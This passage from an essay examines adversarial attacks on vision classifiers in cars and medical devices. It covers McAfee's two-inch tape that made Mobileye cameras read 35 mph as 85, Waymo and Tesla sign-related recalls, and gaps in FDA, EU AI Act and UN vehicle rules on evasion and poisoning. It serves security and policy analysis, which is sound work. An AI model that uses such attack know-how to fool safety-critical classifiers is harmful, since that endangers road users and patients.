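Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues leave open whether health care should act before such a fraud appears. They compare the choice to one made by the early internet's designers, who deliberately left many problems for later, an approach called the procrastination principle. Rules written too early might lock in the wrong threat model. Later cases give this worry some support, because a rule aimed only at adversarial noise would not have stopped Charmoli, Practice Fusion or the fake phone calls.

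The argument against waiting is that medical software changes slowly. According to the 2018 paper, most US hospitals in 2013 still recorded diagnoses with a coding system published in 1978, although its successor had existed since 1990. The switch cost major centres up to $20 million each. If a defence took that long to install, fraudsters would have years to exploit the vulnerability.

Both papers recommend storing a hash of each image when it is captured. This is a reasonable step to take now because it doesn't require predicting which attack will be used. The *Science* article suggests adding it to the standards that US clinical laboratories already have to meet. Insurers could then count how often images change between the scanner and the claim, which nobody can do today. Charmoli's X-rays would have passed the hash check, so insurers would still need the older checks on who bills for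 what, and how often.

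## Road-sign failures and demonstrations on record

Nobody profits from fooling a traffic-sign classifier the way they can from a false insurance claim, and most recorded cases involving signs are tests or accidents. News reports often conflate four kinds of event: a researcher alters a sign to see how a car responds, someone alters a sign to cause harm, a car misreads an unaltered sign, or a car reads a sign correctly but then makes a bad driving decision. Only the first two involve an attacker, and a better classifier would not prevent the last.

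### Two inches of black tape

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the best-known demonstration, part of 18 months of research by the security company McAfee. The team first used stickers to make its own webcam-based classifier label a stop sign as an "added lane" sign. It then switched to speed-limit signs because cars at the time didn't brake for stop signs by themselves.

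Similar stickers on a 35 mph sign worked almost immediately on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which read signs with a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera. The cars displayed 85 mph. The researchers then used fewer and fewer stickers, and the camera kept misreading the sign in the same way. They ended up with one strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

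The cruise control in these cars could take its speed from the sign reader. When the driver double-tapped a lever to switch it on, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The 50 miles per hour in the title of MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* is the difference between the two limits. The driver braked well before the car reached 85.

The team got the idea for the tape from its work with computed stickers, but the tape needs no gradients or substitute model. A car owner who watched the dashboard could have found it by trial and error. The altered sign is also a borderline adversarial example. Mobileye replied that a human could have misread it too, and that it had not designed the camera for fully autonomous driving, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. McAfee reports that many people who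 saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it, but they could have read it as either 35 or 85.

McAfee's team also tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not repeat the error, though the team called this testing "very limited". Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras by then, and its newest cars didn't seem to read signs at all. The demonstration therefore applies to one generation of camera, but neither Tesla nor Mobileye had said it would fix the cameras already on the road. The Register (2020) reported that the EyeQ3 was in more than 40 million vehicles from several makers. McAfee tested it only in Teslas, and other cars may use the camera's sign readings differently.

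### Wrong limits with no attacker

Speed-limit readers also make many mistakes on untouched signs. EU rules have required intelligent speed assistance in new cars since 2024, which displays the current limit and alerts the driver when the limit changes. To be approved, a system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of a 250-mile test and show a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign.

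Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for about 4,500 miles and checked the display each time the speed limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports the results.

| Car | Correct, by distance | Correct, by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

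The two measures differ because a long stretch of road with one speed limit adds many correct miles but only one change of limit. The MG was wrong for 8.7% of the distance and at 25.7% of the changes. If every error began at a change, the average error covered about a third of the average distance between changes for the MG and about a sixth for the BMW. Counting changes is the better test of sign reading because drivers need the information when the limit changes.

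Perception errors caused only some of the failures. Thatcham's chief engineer for these systems said that the Tesla had poorer map data in the countryside and struggled with LED signs. Only the LED problem is probably a camera error, and the published percentages don't separate the two. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that all three cars also displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Software could reject these limits without a better camera.

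Other testers found similar differences between cars. In Heise's *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*, an MG4's system was wrong so often that the testers had to switch it off, while a BMW iX2's made one mistake, when the sun was low. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, found that the BYD Atto 3's speed assistance did not interpret road signs correctly.

On ordinary roads, the MG showed the wrong speed limit at one change in four without any attack. The cars that Wang and colleagues tested on a rooftop recognised every unaltered sign, so reading signs in a car park in good light is probably much easier than reading them on a road. An attacker could also choose which sign the car misreads and perhaps what it reads instead.

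### Closure signs that robotaxis drove past

The clearest official account of missed signs is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the driverless-taxi company Waymo filed with the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo's cars "did not recognize" signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. In May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

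Waymo attributes the defect to its cars sometimes failing to recognise a construction zone (a perception error) and sometimes giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards (a decision error). The report attributes the Phoenix incidents to recognition failures but doesn't separate the May incidents by cause. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, and by June 29 it had updated the software in all of those able to drive without a person.

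On November 5, three Waymo cars again entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The state's published reasons don't establish whether the cars failed to detect the signs or detected them and drove on.

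### Stopping for the bus, then driving on

American school buses have a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out while children get on and off, and drivers have to wait until the bus folds it away. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and down its side, near students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation into the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

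Waymo explained the behaviour that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An August software release had changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars waiting for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and moved off to let it through. They had already responded to the bus, so by the company's account the fault was in the decision, not in perception. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions, and it recalled 3,067 vehicles.

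An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, after the update, is harder to classify. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software apparently could not identify the scene with confidence and the assistant's answer was wrong, but the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

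In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents under review happened after the update. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Red lights without an established cause

Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers and brakes by itself but requires a constantly attentive driver. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic violations by cars using it. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car ran a red light and collided with other vehicles in the junction.

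At least some of the cars had come to a complete stop first. That resembles the school-bus defect, but the same thing would happen if the camera system misclassified the light as green during the wait. Some complainants alleged that the car failed to detect or display the correct signal. NHTSA didn't state in the opening file whether perception was at fault. It planned to examine how well the system detects signals and wrong-way signs, and how it responds to them.

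A newer petition accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones. The evidence so far is four incidents, none involving a crash. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027 to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The cars could have misread the signs, used a wrong map, or had the correct limit but exceeded it.

### Recognising a malicious attack

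Sign tampering is not given as a cause in any of these recalls or investigations. But they mainly concern two companies in one country, and the published files don't mention anyone checking the signs for stickers or tape, so they are weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

The car's behaviour alone would seldom reveal an attack. Low sun, dirt or a wrong map entry could make several cars misread the same sign. If cars accidentally misread one speed-limit change in ten and their errors were independent, five in a row would misread the same sign only once in 100,000 times, but a shared cause would make this more likely. Several of the Tesla red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. Investigators could use a cluster of errors to decide where to look, but they would still have to inspect the sign.

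Vandals have easier ways to attack a stop sign than computing an adversarial sticker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) lists putting a bag over the sign, covering it with a picture of another sign and knocking it over. It also notes that wind blows signs over and that some junctions lack a sign they should have. Designers therefore must build cars that cope with a missing stop sign, and such cars should also cope with one hidden by an attack.

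This is a good argument about hiding attacks, but it doesn't cover McAfee's tape, which made the car read a plausible sign with the wrong number. It also doesn't cover a sign that someone has turned to face the wrong road. The camera would read that sign correctly, much as a medical classifier gives the right label to another patient's scan.

### Does a changing view protect the car?

In 2017, Lu and colleagues gave the best-known reason not to worry about altered road signs. They expected an altered sign to fool a detector only from certain distances and angles. A car could then take a rolling majority vote over its video frames, and the correct readings would outnumber the wrong ones.

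Their measurements support the first step better than the second. They printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those altered with a many-step attack similar to PGD. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. But the detector missed most of the clean signs at that distance, and a majority vote would have missed them too.

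Voting can make an attack more effective. If the percentages at 0.5 metres are the chance of detection in each frame, and frames are independent, a majority vote over nine frames would detect the clean sign 83% of the time and the altered sign only 9% of the time. A car that stores a sign after a single detection would still register the altered one 95% of the time over the same nine frames.

Lu's team also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one case the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in all the others. Later patterns, unlike these, were designed to keep working as the view changed. The stickers in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) made detectors miss real stop signs or report signs that weren't there. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects from frame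 to frame makes attacks harder but doesn't stop carefully designed ones.

Most of the hiding attacks in Wang's car tests failed, which supports the sceptics' conclusion. But the failures were probably due more to differences between detectors than to the changing view, the reason the sceptics gave.

Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can locate a sign but can't be relied on to read the number printed on it. This weakens the argument, which Lu and colleagues did not make, that other sensors will compensate for a fooled camera. Radar and lidar are more useful for limiting the damage. In the school-bus recall, Waymo stressed that the sensors its cars use to avoid people and collisions kept working while the cars drove past the buses.

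A car that has only cameras, such as a Tesla running FSD, lacks this second layer, and fog or glare that hides a sign can also hide a pedestrian. NHTSA has upgraded an investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which now covers more than 3.2 million vehicles, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The agency found evidence that the system can fail to detect that its view has deteriorated and fail to warn the driver in time.

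### Taking away the driver

The opposing argument is that sign errors have done little harm because drivers correct them, and that automation removes the driver. McAfee's test fits this argument well, since the researchers told The Register that a driver would probably notice the car accelerating and brake.

Suppose an attentive driver catches 95% of wrong limits. The BMW's error rate of 9.7% per change would then leave about 0.5% of changes with an uncorrected error. Without a driver, all 9.7% would go uncorrected, so the car would need a sign reader with about one-twentieth the error rate, or other safeguards, to do equally well. Speed assistance that would be tolerable as a dashboard warning could be dangerous if it controlled a driverless car.

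Drivers may stop being a reliable safeguard well before cars operate without them. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD gives drivers enough time to react, because some cars reportedly moved into an opposing lane with little notice. Human drivers make the same mistakes. Five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin while its stop arms were out.

Robotaxi companies replace the driver with remote staff and central monitoring. The Austin incident shows that remote staff can turn a cautious stop into a violation. Central monitoring worked better in some respects, since Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus defect and the company updated every affected car within eight weeks of the first known incident, whereas the old Mobileye cameras in McAfee's test were not updated. But a single software release had spread the defect to the whole fleet, and more incidents occurred after the updates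 for school buses and construction zones.

Removing the human driver looks like the more serious concern on this record, even if attacks stay rare. The safeguards that would protect a robotaxi from an altered sign are mostly the ones that have to catch its ordinary errors, and the recalls show that they sometimes miss those errors.

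## What medical-device and vehicle rules ask manufacturers to assume

Regulators partly limit manufacturers' choice of threat model. They expect to see one before a medical device or, in many countries, a car goes on sale, and the attackers they describe are mostly people who break into computers. Some rules are binding law. Others are guidance, in which an agency recommends one way to comply but accepts alternatives, or voluntary standards, which manufacturers often follow because regulators recognise them.

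### A hostile hospital network

The binding US law is Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA counts a USB port as a way to connect, so almost any scanner or diagnostic program is probably covered. Whether or not the device uses AI, the manufacturer must plan for vulnerabilities that emerge after release, issue patches, give the FDA a list of software components and maintain processes that provide a "reasonable assurance" of security.

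FDA's final guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 3, 2026) recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it. Mirsky and colleagues took the role of such an attacker when they hid a small computer on the cable between a CT scanner and the PACS.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers provide a written threat model, diagrams tracing data between all parts of the system, and penetration-test reports that state how independent the testers were. One diagram should show how an attack could harm many patients at once. The agency considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents, so it asks manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss adversarial noise just because no recorded fraud has involved it.

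The FDA's recommendations don't name evasion, poisoning or model theft, and several details suggest that the agency had ordinary software in mind. It recommends digital signatures on incoming data but warns that they show only that the data is unaltered, not that it is valid, so a signed scan of the wrong patient would pass the signature check. It also recommends checking that values fall within safe limits, but this wouldn't catch adversarial noise, which keeps every pixel within those limits.

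The guidance also gives examples of changes that are unlikely to affect security, including a change to an algorithm that doesn't alter the software's structure or connections. Retraining a classifier seems to fit this description. Manufacturers can submit much less paperwork for such a change, even though retraining can make a classifier far easier or harder to fool, and poisoned data could add a backdoor. The list of software components has a similar gap, because the FDA doesn't ask manufacturers to include the pretrained network they started from.

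It is unclear whether a classifier's weakness to adversarial noise is legally a "vulnerability". The FDA wants manufacturers to treat any known vulnerability that the design doesn't fully fix as a foreseeable risk. Attacks on medical classifiers have been public since 2018, so if the weakness counts as a vulnerability, it already belongs in the risk assessment. However, the patching duties assume that an update can remove the flaw, and the adaptive attacks by Levy and colleagues suggest that nobody can yet do this reliably for adversarial noise.

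### A draft that names the attacks

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that describes all three attacks: inserting false training data, crafting inputs to deceive a model, and using altered data to copy a model or infer its details. The guidance also mentions backdoors. The security company Blue Goat Cyber still described it as a draft on October 22, 2026, so it is not yet a final recommendation.

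The evidence the draft calls for is too weak for the threats it lists. The minimum is penetration testing and fuzzing. Fuzzing means feeding a program malformed input to see whether it malfunctions, but an adversarial X-ray is a well-formed file. Randomly changing its pixels would also be a poor test, because random noise does far less damage than noise of the same strength computed to fool the classifier. A skilled penetration tester might run PGD or an adaptive attack, but the draft doesn't call for either.

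The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns as possible defences against evasion. It tells manufacturers to explain how they handle the resulting loss of accuracy, which is sensible given how much accuracy Mouton's classifiers lost. The FDA's draft should be more cautious about input checks, because an attacker can make altered images pass them, as Yao and colleagues did.

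To build public trust, the draft also asks manufacturers to publish the type of model and the size and source of its training data. Bortsova and colleagues advise against publishing such details because an attacker can use them to build a better substitute model. The FDA lets manufacturers leave out trade secrets, which may resolve the conflict for some products. Patients and doctors have good reasons to want the information. Publishing the general type of network probably reduces security only slightly, since it is easy to guess, but the exact pretrained weights are more sensitive.

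AAMI CR515:2025, a voluntary document, gives manufacturers more detailed advice on threat modelling for devices that use machine learning, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*.

### Article 15 and its attacker

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, the technical measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. This list remains in the August 2026 text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reflects the 2026 amendment.

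The words "unauthorised third parties" fit a hacker better than a dermatologist who alters photographs before sending them to an insurer, because the insurer has authorised the dermatologist to send them. The sentence on poisoning and adversarial examples doesn't specify who the attacker is, so a court could read it to include people with authorised access. I think this broader reading makes more sense, because people who can poison training data often have legitimate access to it, and a rule against poisoning that left them out would achieve little.

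Article 15 sets no perturbation budget, test or pass mark. It requires the manufacturer to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its accuracy under attack. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid adversarial training. For example, the instructions for Mouton's retinal classifier would have to state its lower accuracy on clean scans but could omit its much larger gain in accuracy under attack.

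A separate paragraph requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial robustness. A smudge on a retinal camera's lens would come under the paragraph on errors, and a printed adversarial pattern under the one on attacks. The manufacturer has to deal with both, so the distinction matters less for medical devices than for cars.

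### August 2028 for devices, no date for cars

A medical classifier counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties for these products apply from August 2, 2028. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) confirms that this date covers medical devices, whose makers got 12 more months to comply.

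The earlier date, December 2, 2027, applies to a list of sensitive uses rather than to products. That list includes software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A public insurer's classifier could therefore come under Article 15 eight months before a diagnostic classifier does. A private insurer's claims checker might come under neither date and is probably not a medical device, so the rules largely do not cover the scenario that worried Finlayson and colleagues most.

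Article 15 may not apply in full to medical devices even in 2028, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* lets the European Commission limit specific duties where sector law protects people equally well. According to Mondaq, the Commission must adopt the details by August 2, 2027. EU device law already requires information security and protection against unauthorised access, but it doesn't name poisoning or adversarial examples, so the Commission would have difficulty showing that device law protects people equally well against these attacks.

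Cars are in a different group of products, Section B of the Act's Annex I, and for most purposes the Act doesn't apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, under articles that have applied since July 27, 2026. The amendment moved machinery into the same group, and the new rules for machinery should apply by August 2, 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). For the group in general, the European Union says only that sector laws will follow "in due course". European car makers therefore have no deadline for showing that a sign reader resists adversarial examples.

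### What car makers already have to show

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, and Japan and other countries use it too. The United States does not use it. American car makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's cybersecurity advice is voluntary, though the agency can seek a recall over a dangerous defect, whatever the cause.

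Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it can manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. It must then assess the risks for each type of vehicle, test its protections, watch for new attacks and report at least once a year. Every assessment must consider the threats listed in an annex, which include staff who abuse their privileges, intruders on the manufacturer's servers, corrupted software updates, false messages inside the car, unauthorised replacement sensors, and copying of proprietary software from the vehicle.

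The list therefore includes theft of a sign classifier's weights from the car, but not the use of those weights to design a sticker, and it doesn't mention poisoned training data. The entry closest to a sticker attack, listed under the car's external connections, covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an approval authority could ask about stickers but doesn't have to.

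ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021, gives manufacturers a method for the risk assessment, and many use it to show that they comply with Regulation 155. The analyst lists what needs protection, works out how someone could attack it, and rates the harm and the feasibility. The analyst can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment that an attack takes. These factors largely match the attacker's knowledge, access and limits in a threat model.

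McAfee's strip of tape would score as very easy because, once the researchers had published the attack, anyone could apply the tape in a minute without tools or knowledge of the camera. The computed stickers in Wang's tests would score as harder, and their score should differ between cars because the only two successful patterns both worked on the same car model.

The standard also offers a simpler method, which rates attacks over a network as the most feasible and attacks that need physical access as the least. This method works well for thefts in which the thief has to open the car to reach a cable. It could give a badly misleading rating for a sticker placed on a traffic sign, because the attacker has to visit the sign but never needs to touch the car.

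ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must argue that the AI's errors won't create an unreasonable risk, with evidence that includes how they collected and checked the training data. These checks might catch a mislabelled stop sign whether the label was a mistake or sabotage. But developers who look only for accidental errors won't search for a hidden trigger, and checking labels won't reveal a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images are correctly labelled.

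### Whose problem is a sticker?

Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A sticker on a public sign doesn't interfere with any component. The camera works, the software runs as written, and nobody has entered the vehicle. A security team could reasonably conclude that no cyberattack has occurred.

The safety team might conclude that an attack on a sign is the security team's problem. Its main standard for hazards that occur without a fault, ISO 21448, covers a camera that works properly but misreads a dirty or damaged sign, and it excludes cybersecurity threats. The safety team therefore has to deal with the problem if a car misses a stop sign because a teenager put a band's sticker on it, but can pass it to the security team if an attacker computed the same pattern, even though the security team would see no intrusion.

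Manufacturers should treat every altered sign as a foreseeable road condition. A car can't determine why someone put a sticker on a sign, and it has to handle missing, faded and covered signs anyway. Intent still matters for estimating the risk, because accidental damage is scattered, while an attacker can choose the most dangerous junction and a pattern that works on a popular car. The security team should therefore identify the worst case, and the safety team should make sure the car handles it safely.

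Car makers share responsibility with road authorities, who have to inspect and repair signs, and the police, who can pursue whoever defaced them. But the authorities and police can't help much if human drivers still read the sign correctly and nobody reports it. Mobileye replied to McAfee that a person could have misread the taped sign too. That is a reasonable defence for a camera that assists a driver, but a poor one for a driverless car, because its maker has removed the person who might have noticed that 85 mph was wrong for the road.

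Regulation 155 should at least make published attacks harder to ignore, because it requires manufacturers to monitor threats and report on them every year. A manufacturer would need a reason to leave something like McAfee's tape out of its report, even if it decided that the tape isn't a cyberattack.

### Where the rules leave gaps

In the table, "named" means the rule or guidance mentions the attack, and "general" means a broader duty or method could cover it. Section 524B is binding but too broad to compare by type of access, so the first column shows the FDA guidance that interprets it.

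| Attacker's access | FDA cybersecurity guidance (final, not binding) | FDA AI guidance (draft) | AI Act, Article 15 (binding; devices from August 2028) | UN Regulation 155 (binding where adopted) | ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box access | General | Named | Named | Theft of software named, stickers made with it not | General |
| Query-only access | General, through logging | Named | Named | Not named | General |
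| Substitute model only | Not named | Named, but no suitable test required | Named | Not named | General |
| Physical scene | Not named | Adversarial inputs named, patient swaps not | Adversarial inputs named, patient swaps not | Only as "any other relevant risk" | General, but the security and safety teams may each leave it to the other |
| Digital image before classification | Named | Named | Named | Named | General |
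| Training data | Not named | Named | Named | Not named | Data errors covered, sabotage only in general terms |
| Model files, code or updates | Code and updates named, pretrained weights not | Named | Pretrained components named | Updates named, pretrained weights not | General |
| Insider access | General, through limited privileges and logs | General | Unclear, because of "unauthorised third parties" | Named for staff with access to servers | General |
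| Billing, or commands after classification | Billing not covered | Billing not covered | Billing not covered | False messages inside the car named | General |
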